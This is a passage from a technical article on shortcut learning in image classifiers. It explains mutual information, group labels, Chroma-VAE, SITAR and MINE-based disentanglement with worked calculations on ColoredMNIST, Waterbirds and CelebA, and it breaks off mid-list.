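# Separating shortcut features from task features by mutual information when group labels are missing

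## Shortcuts, groups and mutual information

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a classifier gets its training examples right by relying on a feature its users did not intend it to use. The feature happens to accompany the correct answer in the training data, like the grass behind a cow or the marks a particular X-ray machine leaves on its images, and accuracy falls sharply on data where it doesn't. One family of remedies divides the network's internal representation into a block for the unwanted feature and a block for the task features, so that the final decision can use the second block alone. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, can define what it means for the two blocks to be separate, and some methods also train on it directly. Separating them is hard when nobody has labelled the unwanted feature in the data.

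### What counts as a shortcut

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can score well using only the background.

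Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use this example to define terms that the field uses inconsistently. Relevant features, often called *core features*, are those a model should use to solve the task in the intended way. In this example, they are the characteristics of the bird itself. A *spurious correlation* is a correlation between the label and any feature that is not relevant. A *shortcut* occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, so a spurious correlation in a dataset does no harm if the model trained on it relies on other features. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature itself, when it predicts the label in the training data and the model uses it although its users do not want it to.

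Whether a correlation is spurious does not depend on its strength. Steinmann and colleagues criticise an earlier definition for making it depend on strength, since a correlation can be perfect, with every waterbird on water, and still be spurious. They distinguish correlations that come from the world from those that come from sampling. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so a larger or more careful sample would still contain that correlation. If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, the correlation would come from sampling, and better data collection could remove it.

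Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three other definitions of a shortcut in the literature: a feature that fails when the data distribution shifts, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. Their own definition compares two features, α and β. They measure how often the model wrongly gives different labels to pairs of inputs that differ in α but agree in β, then do the same with the two features exchanged. If the first error rate is higher, α is a shortcut relative to β for that model. This definition is precise, but computing it requires the true labels and the values of both features, which is more than most people with a shortcut problem have.

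"Confounder" also has two meanings. In causal inference it means a common cause of two variables, and Steinmann and colleagues would like to reserve it for that meaning. Medical-imaging studies mostly use it for a known and labelled attribute, such as sex or scanner, that correlates with the diagnosis.

### Ordinary training and the latent code

The classifiers discussed here have two stages. An *encoder* turns the input x into a vector of numbers z, the *latent code*, and a classifier, often very small, predicts the label from z. The individual numbers in z have no assigned meaning. Information about the bird and the background can both be spread across all of them, so a method has to impose a split between the two.

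The usual training procedure is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. Given n training examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss smallest:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula contains only images and labels, so any feature that lowers the average loss will do, whether or not it is part of what makes a bird a waterbird. Networks trained this way often learn the feature that is easiest to fit, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give background textures, colour casts and watermarks as typical cases in images. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the core features may also be noisier than the spurious ones, in which case the shortcut is the better predictor on the data at hand. Large networks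 can also memorise the few training examples on which the shortcut fails, so they never have to learn the core feature from them.

### Groups, and who labels them

A *group* is the set of examples that share both a class and a value of the shortcut feature. A *group label* records the pair, for instance "waterbird on land". Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, which can differ greatly in size. Only 56 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on this set by ERM. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst, a figure called the *worst-group accuracy*. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the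 worst group, so the networks had fitted the rare training images, but what they learned from those images did not carry over to new ones.

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method in the same paper, directly minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, but it needs a group label for every training image. With regularisation strong enough to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, it brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. ERM with equally strong regularisation fell to 21.3%.

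Group labels are often missing. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) describes group labelling as expensive, labour-intensive and open to human bias. Waterbirds is easy to label because its makers chose the backgrounds themselves. In a hospital dataset, someone would have to go back through the images, and could label only the shortcuts that people had already noticed.

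It also matters whether group labels are missing only from the training set, which developers use to fit the network, or also from the validation set, which they use to choose its settings and decide which saved version to keep. Many methods that train without group labels still use them in validation. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) identifies four well-known examples, including Just Train Twice (JTT), which gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on group-balanced data. A newer method, *ProME* (2026), trains its encoder without group labels, then uses group-annotated validation data to repair the classifier, tune it and pick the final version. The benchmark in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by worst-group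 accuracy, whether or not the method used group labels earlier. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but none of the results show how the methods perform without any group labels.

How useful the validation labels are depends on how many rare examples the validation set holds. Delzer and Bender kept both the data and the minority groups small to imitate medical practice. They found that model selection became unreliable even with correct group labels, because the rare groups had too few validation images to measure performance reliably. They also tried replacing hand-made labels with labels from an automated tool that clusters heatmaps of what the network attended to, but the tool had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance. In *Chroma-VAE*, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report that their method, which confines the shortcut to a small part of the latent code,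 usually works without group labels in validation as well.

### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable Y with probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47. The conditional entropy H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one learns A. *Mutual information* is the difference:

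I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Witten, in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018), explains mutual information with a sender and a receiver. Alice sends a message, Bob hears a possibly garbled version, and the mutual information is how much Bob learns about the message from what he hears. The quantity is symmetric, so A gives as much information about Y as Y does about A. It is zero only when the two are independent, whereas a correlation coefficient can be zero even when a non-linear relation remains. Mutual information can also be applied to a long vector and a category, for which there is no obvious way to use a correlation coefficient.

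Mutual information also suits this problem because if C is computed from B alone, C cannot contain more information about A than B does. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) states this as the data processing inequality. So if the block of the latent code reserved for the core features has zero mutual information with the background, no classifier that reads only that block can exploit the background, however powerful the classifier is. However, mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors with unknown distributions. Han and Zou, for example, replace it with a more tractable bound in their training objective.

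*Conditional mutual information* is what two variables still share once one already knows a third:

I(A;B|Y) = H(A|Y) − H(A|B,Y)

In a shortcut problem, the third variable is usually the class label. Background and bird type are associated in Waterbirds because both are associated with the label. Conditioning on the label means asking whether the background still gives any information about the bird among waterbirds only.

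### ColoredMNIST in bits

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real photographs, but ColoredMNIST is simple enough to make this possible. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced this dataset, which is constructed from the MNIST handwritten digits in three steps.

1. Sort the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. This is the digit class, the core feature.
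2. Flip the digit class with probability 0.25. The result is the label the network has to predict.
3. Flip the label with probability 0.1. The result decides whether the image is red or green.

The original version has two training sets, with colour flips of 0.1 and 0.2, and the method proposed with it uses the difference between them as a clue. Yang and colleagues use only the 0.1 set, which removes that clue. The figures below are for their version.

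When a balanced binary variable passes through a flip of probability p, the mutual information between the original and the result is 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. The formula is a standard one for noisy communication channels, and *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives it in that setting. With balanced classes:

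I(colour; label) = 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits

I(digit class; label) = 1 − H(0.25) = 1 − 0.811 ≈ 0.19 bits

Colour carries almost three times as much information about the label as the digit does, and knowing both is little better than knowing the colour alone. Colour and digit class disagree on 30% of the images, and the label matches the colour in three quarters of those. Always following the colour is therefore the most accurate rule on the training distribution, and it is right for 90% of images. The digit can make a prediction more or less confident, but it never justifies changing the prediction.

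ERM performs roughly like a classifier that reads only the colour. Such a classifier would get 90% on new data with the training correlation and 10% on data with the correlation reversed, while one that read the digit class perfectly would get 75% on both. The ERM classifier that Yang and colleagues trained, with class labels but no group labels, got 87.8% and 17.8%. Arjovsky and colleagues had found much the same with their two training sets, with 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the reversed test.

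Mutual information accounts for the outcome without any appeal to simplicity, but colour is also the easier feature to learn. Li and colleagues trained a network on a two-class version of the dataset and found that it learned colour rapidly at the start, while the digit became dominant only later. Mutual information doesn't measure how soon a network learns a feature. Even if two features carried the same number of bits about the label, a network could still learn one much sooner than the other.

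Mutual information also ignores the direction of an association. In the reversed test set, colour still carries 0.53 bits about the label, because a rule that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten. A model that learned the colour rule scores poorly on an *inverted* test set like this one. In a *balanced* test set, colour and label are independent, so their mutual information is zero.

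### What a split has to achieve

The two blocks of the latent code are the *shortcut part* and the *task part*. A good split meets two requirements. First, each part holds its own feature, so that one can read the colour from the shortcut part and the digit class from the task part. Second, neither part holds the other's feature. *Leakage* is information about the shortcut that can be read from the task part, or information about the task that can be read from the shortcut part. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since copying the whole code into both parts satisfies the first and filling both with zeros satisfies the second.

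The second requirement causes a problem when features are correlated. A perfect split of ColoredMNIST would put exactly the colour in one part and exactly the digit class in the other. Because colour and digit class disagree on only 30% of the images, the two parts would share 1 − H(0.3), or about 0.12 bits. A method that reduced their mutual information to zero on this training data would have to damage at least one of them. Penalising conditional mutual information avoids this. Given the label, colour depends only on its own coin flip, so I(colour; digit class | label) is exactly zero and the penalty would not alter the perfect split.

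In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) measure how much of a task remains in language datasets after taking out the shortcuts. They name the shortcuts in advance, for example the share of punctuation marks or the word overlap between two sentences. They then train one model on those alone and another on the full text, and take the difference in loss as an estimate of H(label | shortcut) − H(label | whole input). By this measure, a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another needs about 0.4 nats (0.58 bits) more task-specific information than one for spotting duplicate questions. This interpretation assumes that the shortcut part and the task part of the input are independent. In ColoredMNIST they are not, and the formula gives 0.07 bits for the digit class, whose mutual information with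 the label is 0.19 bits. The difference is the same 0.12 bits of overlap with colour.

All of these calculations assume that colour is the shortcut, which the class labels alone cannot establish. With the labels, we can measure how many bits each feature carries about the class, but a large number may belong to a shortcut or to an excellent core feature. Han and Zou meet this problem when they train a classifier to guess the spurious attribute, since high mutual information with the label is not enough to identify it. Kamath and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), ran ColoredMNIST with the roles exchanged, so that colour kept a stable relation to the label and the digit did not. The exchange leaves the abstract problem of two bits and a label unchanged. Even in Waterbirds, someone who wanted to classify habitats would call the background the core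 feature. Identifying colour as unwanted therefore requires something beyond the class labels, such as an annotation or an assumption that shortcuts are the features a network needs the least capacity to store.

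## Confining the shortcut to a small part of an autoencoder's code

Chroma-VAE, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2022, relies on the assumption that a shortcut takes little capacity to store. A network learns to reconstruct the training images from their latent codes, while a classifier learns to predict the label from one block of each code. If the shortcut takes less capacity than any other way to predict the label, the first block should encode the shortcut and the other block should encode the rest of the image. A second classifier then learns to predict the label from the other block, and the method uses this classifier's predictions. Training needs class labels but no group labels. Yang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use a generative classifier to learn a representation free of shortcuts. In later tests, the split failed under some conditions.

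### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an input x to a latent code z, and a decoder, which is trained to rebuild x from z. It needs no labels, because the input is also the target. In the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), the encoder outputs a distribution over codes, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each unit of the code. The decoder receives μ + σε, where ε is drawn anew each time from a standard normal distribution. Writing the noise this way lets the training signal pass back through μ and σ to the encoder.

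The model also has a prior, p(z), which is a distribution over codes that doesn't depend on the input image. Usually, each unit follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of the others.

Training should make the real images probable under the model, but computing the probability of an image would mean averaging over every possible code. A VAE therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO:

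ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes z for the image x, and E averages over codes drawn from it. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are the same.

With normal distributions, the divergence has a simple formula. A unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds

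½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

A unit that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the divergence, but it also gives the decoder no information. To carry information, a unit needs a mean that varies with the image or less noise. A unit with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits. The divergence in effect penalizes capacity, so storing a detail lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the divergence. The β-VAE, a variant, multiplies the divergence by a number β, usually greater than 1.

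### Two blocks and two classifiers

Chroma-VAE divides the units of the code into a block z₁, meant to become the shortcut part, and a block z₂, meant to become the task part. Training has two stages.

1. Train the encoder, the decoder and a first classifier together. The decoder reconstructs the image from the whole code, while the classifier sees only the means of z₁.
2. Discard the first classifier and freeze the encoder. Train a new classifier to predict the label from the means of z₂, and use this one on new images.

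The loss in the first stage, summed over the training images, is

loss = −Σ [ELBO(x) + λ log p(y|z₁)]

The factor λ gives the label enough weight that the reconstruction doesn't dominate the classification. An image has thousands of pixels, so its log-probability is far larger in magnitude than a single label's.

The class labels can influence the encoder only through z₁, whereas the reconstruction error influences it through both blocks. The encoder stays frozen in the second stage because, if the second classifier could adjust it, ordinary training would bring the shortcut back into z₂.

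The method adds two size settings, the total number of units and the fraction of them in z₁. On ColoredMNIST, Yang and colleagues used 32 units with a quarter in z₁, so the first-stage classifier had 8 units. On the larger image sets they put half of the code in z₁, which for CelebA meant 64 of 128 units, a small number compared with the size of the image but not with the rest of the code. When they gave z₁ three quarters of the code on ColoredMNIST, it encoded the digit as well as the colour, which left little in z₂ to use for classification.

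### Why the shortcut should end up in the first block

The argument for the method comes from the *information bottleneck*, the idea that a network trained to classify tends towards a representation z₁ that contains much information about the label y and as little as possible about the rest of the input x. The mutual information I(z₁;y) should therefore be high and I(z₁;x) low. A feature that predicts the label well and fits into a few bits meets both conditions, and Yang and colleagues argue that shortcuts are often such features.

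They tested the idea by adding a shortcut to CelebA photographs. The task was to tell blond hair from other hair, and they pasted a blue patch of 10 by 10 pixels onto each blond example with probability 0.9. Recording whether the patch is present takes at most 1 bit. They trained an ordinary classifier, froze it, and then trained a separate decoder to rebuild the photographs from the classifier's hidden layer. The decoder reproduced the patch sharply but the faces much less accurately, and faces in images with the patch came out as nearly the same generic face. The decoder had no influence on what the classifier learned, so the hidden layer had apparently kept the patch and lost most of the face.

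Next they trained three networks with hidden layers of 4, 32 and 128 units and used Grad-CAM to compare them, which highlights the regions of an image that do most to raise a network's output. With 4 units, the highlighted area concentrated on the patch. The larger layers also responded to other parts of the photograph. The published heatmaps, averaged over training, show a single test image, so they only illustrate the trend.

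*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) gives some mathematical support to the argument for Chroma-VAE. In its toy model, the core feature is an exclusive-or, which no single input reveals on its own, and the shortcut is a simpler feature. The paper proves that the shortcut inevitably dominates during training when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. But "simpler" here means easier to compute, while the argument for Chroma-VAE is about how many bits a feature takes to store, and the answer to an exclusive-or also fits into one bit.

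ColoredMNIST has the same complication. Colour and digit class are both binary, so a block with room for one has room for the other, and the space they take up can't alone explain why colour goes into z₁. They differ in how much they help the first classifier. Colour is much more informative, and the digit class adds only 0.07 bits for a classifier that already has the colour. Once colour is in z₁, adding the digit would therefore reduce the classification loss only slightly.

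If the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training, the core feature adds no information about the label and the pressure disappears. Yang and colleagues therefore expect their method to do better as the correlation gets stronger. Methods such as JTT do worse, because they learn from the training examples on which the shortcut fails, and a perfect shortcut leaves no such examples.

### The mutual information inside the ELBO

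According to the 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Chroma-VAE uses a mutual information criterion to make the two parts of its code encode different information. The loss has no separate mutual information term, but the KL divergence contains one that can be isolated in two steps.

Let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole training set, as opposed to q(z|x), the distribution for one image. The first step splits the average divergence into two:

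average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is the information the code holds about the image. The second measures how far the overall distribution of codes departs from the prior. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) use this split and divide the second term into the dependence among individual units and a remainder for each unit. In *Structured Disentangled Representations*, Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018) do the same for blocks of units, which is the version that applies here.

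Because the prior treats all units as independent, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂). Multiplying and dividing by q(z₁)q(z₂) inside the logarithm gives

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = E[log q(z₁,z₂) / (q(z₁)q(z₂))] + E[log q(z₁)/p(z₁)] + E[log q(z₂)/p(z₂)]

= I(z₁;z₂) + KL(q(z₁) ‖ p(z₁)) + KL(q(z₂) ‖ p(z₂))

Every VAE with a factorised prior penalises the mutual information between any two blocks of its code. Chroma-VAE doesn't have to estimate this penalty, because the formula for each image's divergence already includes it. Weighting the terms of the divergence separately, as Chen and colleagues and Esmaeili and colleagues do, requires approximating q(z) from small batches, because the exact distribution depends on the entire dataset.

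What the penalty does is easier to see in another form. The encoder adds noise to each unit independently, so z₁ and z₂ are independent once the image is fixed, and it follows that

I(x;z) + I(z₁;z₂) = I(x;z₁) + I(x;z₂)

The penalty counts information twice if both blocks store it. Suppose that half the digits are red and each block records the colour exactly. The decoder gains 1 bit about the image, but the penalty is 2 bits. Dropping one copy would reduce the penalty by 1 bit and barely affect the reconstruction. The first classifier needs the copy in z₁, so training removes the one in z₂.

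This account explains the method, but the method uses ordinary rather than conditional mutual information, so it penalises even a perfect split of ColoredMNIST for the 0.12 bits that colour and digit class share. At the standard setting, that penalty is tiny compared with the image reconstruction loss.

### What happens when beta rises

If the implicit term keeps the blocks separate, a heavier penalty might improve the split. Yang and colleagues trained Chroma-VAE on ColoredMNIST with five values of β and measured the second classifier's accuracy on test data with the training correlation and on test data with the correlation reversed.

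| β | Training correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| 1 (standard) | 72.5% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| 10 | 63.1% | 62.8% |
| 100 | 50.6% | 49.4% |

Raising β worsened performance, which fell to chance at β = 100. Yang and colleagues suggest that a penalty on dependence cannot disentangle colour from digit because both correlate with the label, and so with each other.

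The two columns suggest a simpler explanation, that the second classifier is losing information about the digit rather than relying on colour again. If colour had leaked into the task part, it would raise accuracy on the first test set and lower it on the second, but the two accuracies fall together and stay within about a point of each other from β = 1 upwards.

One would expect this because β also multiplies the other part of the penalty, I(x;z), which measures the code's information about the image. Esmaeili and colleagues warn that a large β can lead the encoder to discard more of the input, and Chen and colleagues found that high values made the code less useful. The sizes of the two terms also fit this explanation. A code that held exactly the colour and the digit class would store about 1.88 bits about the image, nearly sixteen times the 0.12 bits that its two blocks shared. At β =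 100, storing one more bit lowers the loss only if it improves the reconstruction by more than 100 bits.

The ablation therefore can't confirm that the implicit mutual information term causes the separation. At β = 0.5 the columns differ by 1.7 points in the direction that leakage would produce, but this is one small difference without error bars. A proper test would change the weight on I(z₁;z₂) and keep the weight on I(x;z) fixed. The objective of Esmaeili and colleagues would allow this because it weights the two terms separately.

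### Accuracy with class labels only

On ColoredMNIST, the second classifier reached 72.4% accuracy on the reversed test set, compared with 17.8% for ERM. A classifier that uses only the digit can reach at most 75%. The first classifier, which uses the shortcut part, scored 14.5%, close to ERM. Reconstruction alone did not help. A standard VAE with a classifier on its whole code scored 13.2%, and a classifier on top of a VAE trained without labels scored 11.4%, so the improvement comes from the split.

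In the same experiment, Chroma-VAE surprisingly scored seven points higher than a network that Yang and colleagues trained on black-and-white digits, which reached 65.6% without any colour to rely on. Chroma-VAE's best second classifier used *k-nearest neighbours* rather than a neural network. This method finds the k training codes closest to a new one and takes a vote among their labels. Here k was the square root of the number of training examples, and a vote among that many neighbours averages out much of the label noise in ColoredMNIST. Some of the seven-point advantage may therefore come from the voting.

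Yang and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs where every blond person had the blue patch, on photographs without patches, and on photographs where only people who were not blond had it. ERM scored 99.8%, 90.9% and 4.5% respectively, and Chroma-VAE scored 95.6%, 91.8% and 87.2%. A classifier unaffected by the patch scored 95.6%, 94.6% and 92.1%, so Chroma-VAE matched it on the first set but trailed by about 5 points on the last. Yang and colleagues conclude that z₁ had absorbed some useful features of hair colour along with the patch. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) raises the same concern about learned spurious features generally, since they may still encode information about the class and removing them can remove what the classifier needs. Its method trains one branch on the class and another on inferred labels for the spurious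 feature, and cleans up the features with projections built from both branches' classifiers.

In the larger tests, Yang and colleagues made two CelebA tasks and Dominoes harder by removing every training example on which the shortcut failed. Each Dominoes image joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of a coat or a dress, with the clothing as the core feature and the digit as the shortcut. The chest X-ray task was to detect pneumonia in about 20,000 images from two collections. About 90% of the images from one collection were negative and about 90% from the other were positive, so a model could usually predict the label from marks left by the X-ray machines.

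| Task (shortcut) | ERM, average / worst group | JTT, average / worst group | Chroma-VAE, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair (gender) | 64.2% / 29.4% | 65.3% / 28.3% | 82.0% / 54.4% |
| CelebA, attractive (smiling) | 62.5% / 21.5% | 64.7% / 30.0% | 66.9% / 53.1% |
| Dominoes, clothing (digit) | 50.4% / 0.6% | 50.6% / 0.8% | 78.5% / 73.8% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia (machine marks) | 85.0% / 10.3% | 64.2% / 52.3% | 59.9% / 57.8% |

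None of the three methods used group labels during training, but the CelebA training set was filtered with them. This filtering helps Chroma-VAE because it makes the shortcut a perfect predictor.

Chroma-VAE had the best worst-group accuracy on all four tasks, but random guessing would get about 50% in every group because each task has two classes. Dominoes is the clearest success. In both CelebA tasks, worst-group accuracy was only a few points above guessing, although the average accuracy of 82.0% for blond hair shows that the classifier had learned something about hair.

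On the X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 10.3% to 57.8%, while average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 59.9%. The classifier had stopped depending on the machine marks, but it was still poor at detecting pneumonia. Yang and colleagues attribute this poor performance to the VAE. If the VAE cannot model X-rays well, details that matter for the diagnosis are missing from the code, and no classifier that reads z₂ can recover them.

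### Large shortcuts and weak image models

Yang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. It depends on the VAE, and some shortcuts are not small. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the entire background, which can take more information to describe than the bird. They did not test their method on Waterbirds.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, tested Chroma-VAE on 64 by 64 pixel images, using a training set that contained only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Chroma-VAE's worst-group accuracy was 11.2%, compared with 23.9% for ERM. They take this as evidence that splitting the code is brittle when the shortcut has many dimensions.

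The average accuracies complicate that reading. Backgrounds in the test set are balanced within each class, so a classifier that followed only the background would average 50%. ERM averaged 56.8% and Chroma-VAE 70.5%. Landbirds make up 78% of the test images, so a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would average 78%, with 0% in its worst group. Chroma-VAE's scores look more like a bias toward the more common class than reliance on the background. If so, the main problem was that the task part held too little information about the bird. A small VAE working on small images could cause this, as could a shortcut part that encoded the bird along with the background.

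A second test by the same group used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of tissue in which the task is to detect tumours. The shortcut comes from differences in staining and scanning between hospitals. Chroma-VAE scored 82.6% on the hospitals in its training data and 74.5% on new ones, a drop of 8 points. ERM dropped 14 points, from 95.6% to 81.6%. The split may have removed some of the dependence on hospital, but it harmed tumour detection by more, so Chroma-VAE still scored lower than ERM on new hospitals. For CelebA, the Chroma-VAE figures that Pal and colleagues report are identical to those from 2022, with a spread of zero, so they don't count as a replication.

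The most serious objection from Pal and colleagues concerns the second classifier, which Yang and colleagues present as a flexible choice. Pal and colleagues say that most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappears when logistic regression or a small neural network replaces k-nearest neighbours. They give no figures for this, but they think the shortcut remains in the task part at a reduced scale. K-nearest neighbours relies on distances, so a feature that varies only slightly has little effect on the vote. Logistic regression can restore the feature's influence by giving it a large weight.

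The VAE's objective allows this. The KL divergence limits the information in the noisy codes that the decoder receives, while the second classifier reads the noiseless means. For example, a unit of z₂ might have a standard deviation that is always 1 and a mean of 0.1 for red images and −0.1 for green ones. It adds only 0.005 nats to the loss, less than a hundredth of a bit, because the noise almost completely hides the difference. Yet the sign of the mean gives the colour with certainty, so a linear classifier could read a full bit of colour from a unit that would barely raise the penalty on I(z₁;z₂). If this happens in practice, low mutual information between the noisy blocks doesn't guarantee that the task part is free of the shortcut.

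### Keeping the whole code, or using a better image model

Pal and colleagues' method, SITAR, avoids the problem by not splitting the code. It trains a VAE and a classifier together and measures how strongly each unit correlates with the label. During training, it adds the most noise to the most correlated units and applies an extra penalty when the noise changes the classifier's output. The shortcut stays in the code, but the classifier becomes less sensitive to it. Like Chroma-VAE, SITAR assumes that the shortcut is more closely related to the label than the core feature is.

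On ColoredMNIST, SITAR reached 70.3% accuracy on reversed data even when colour perfectly predicted the training label, while ERM and JTT both scored 0%. On the filtered CelebA tasks, its worst-group accuracies were 58.9% for blond hair and 61.0% for attractiveness, somewhat above Chroma-VAE's. On filtered Waterbirds it reached only 31.0%, so it also performs poorly on small images with large backgrounds.

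The two methods also respond differently to β. SITAR fails when β is small, scoring about 10% on reversed ColoredMNIST, and works once β reaches 1. Its noise can target colour only if colour has its own unit, which a higher β encourages. Chroma-VAE needs this separation less because its first classifier already draws colour into a designated block, so raising β mostly just loses information.

Where the VAE models images poorly, Yang and colleagues suggested replacing it with a stronger model, such as a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Later results indicate that a strong generative model can avoid much of the reliance on shortcuts even without splitting the code. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained diffusion models to generate images of a given class. To classify a new image, they add noise to it,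 use the model to remove the noise under each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. They reason that a model of p(x|y) has to account for the whole image, so learning the shortcut alone is not enough.

On Waterbirds, this classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ERM. On CelebA, with blond hair as the label, it reached 69.4%, compared with 50.5% for ERM. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained without group labels and selected models by accuracy on ordinary validation data, so this is a stricter test of label-free performance than most.

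Yang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about generative models alone. In the blue-patch experiment, a class-conditional generative classifier scored 4.0% when the patch was on the wrong class, no better than ERM. The two findings are hard to compare directly because one concerns a tiny artificial patch and the other natural backgrounds and faces, and because diffusion models represent images far better than the earlier models did. The standard Waterbirds and CelebA training sets also contain some examples on which the shortcut fails, whereas Pal and colleagues had removed all such examples. The apparent weakness of generative classifiers in 2022 may have come partly from the image models, so it is unclear how much a split would add to a diffusion model trained on the same data.

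## Penalising the information two parts share

Chroma-VAE penalises dependence between its two blocks only as a by-product of the KL divergence, so raising that penalty also removes information about the image. A more direct approach is to estimate the dependence during training and add the estimate to the loss with its own weight. This usually requires a shortcut label for every training image. The estimate can also be wrong, and zero dependence is the wrong goal when the shortcut and the core feature are correlated.

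### The loss and its labels

As in Chroma-VAE, z₁ stands for the shortcut part of the code and z₂ for the task part. One classifier predicts the class label y from z₂, and another predicts the value s of the shortcut from z₁. The general loss is

loss = task loss(y, z₂) + shortcut loss(s, z₁) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts, and λ sets its weight. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses this form with linear classifiers to compare several choices of D. The shortcuts in that paper are confounders with labels, such as a patient's sex.

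D discourages the encoder from copying the whole code into both parts. The encoder could still make D zero by leaving z₁ empty and putting everything, including the shortcut, in z₂. The shortcut loss prevents this, but it needs the value of s for each training image, which is in effect a group label.

Some methods use the shortcut label differently. In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020) penalise the information that the whole code carries about the label s, without using a separate shortcut part. In *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue that a label such as "red" doesn't capture the similarity to colours in other images, such as pink or ruby. They extract a shortcut part and compare it with the task part, both within an image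 and across images with similar shortcut values. Both methods need shortcut labels in training.

### MINE and its training loop

The mutual information between z₁ and z₂ is the KL divergence between the distribution of real pairs, in which both parts come from the same image, and that of mismatched pairs, in which they come from two images drawn independently. If the parts are independent, the two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero.

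Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, turned this into an estimator called MINE. A small network T assigns a score to each pair, and for any T

I(z₁;z₂) ≥ E_real[T(z₁,z₂)] − ln E_mismatched[exp T(z₁,z₂)]

The right-hand side equals the mutual information when T is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability among real pairs to its probability among mismatched ones. Apart from sampling error, no other T gives a larger value, so training T to maximise the right-hand side brings the estimate closer to the true mutual information.

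Suppose that, on ColoredMNIST, one part holds exactly the colour and the other exactly the digit class. The two agree in 70% of real pairs and 50% of mismatched pairs. The best T assigns ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34, to a pair that agrees and ln(0.3/0.5), or about −0.51, to one that disagrees. Its average score over real pairs is 0.08 nats and the second term is zero, so the estimate is 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits, which is the true value. A network that gave every pair the same score would estimate zero.

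In the general loss, training alternates between T and the encoder.

1. Draw a batch of images and compute z₁ and z₂ for each.
2. Shuffle the z₁ vectors among the images to make mismatched pairs.
3. Keep the encoder fixed and update T to raise the estimate, usually several times.
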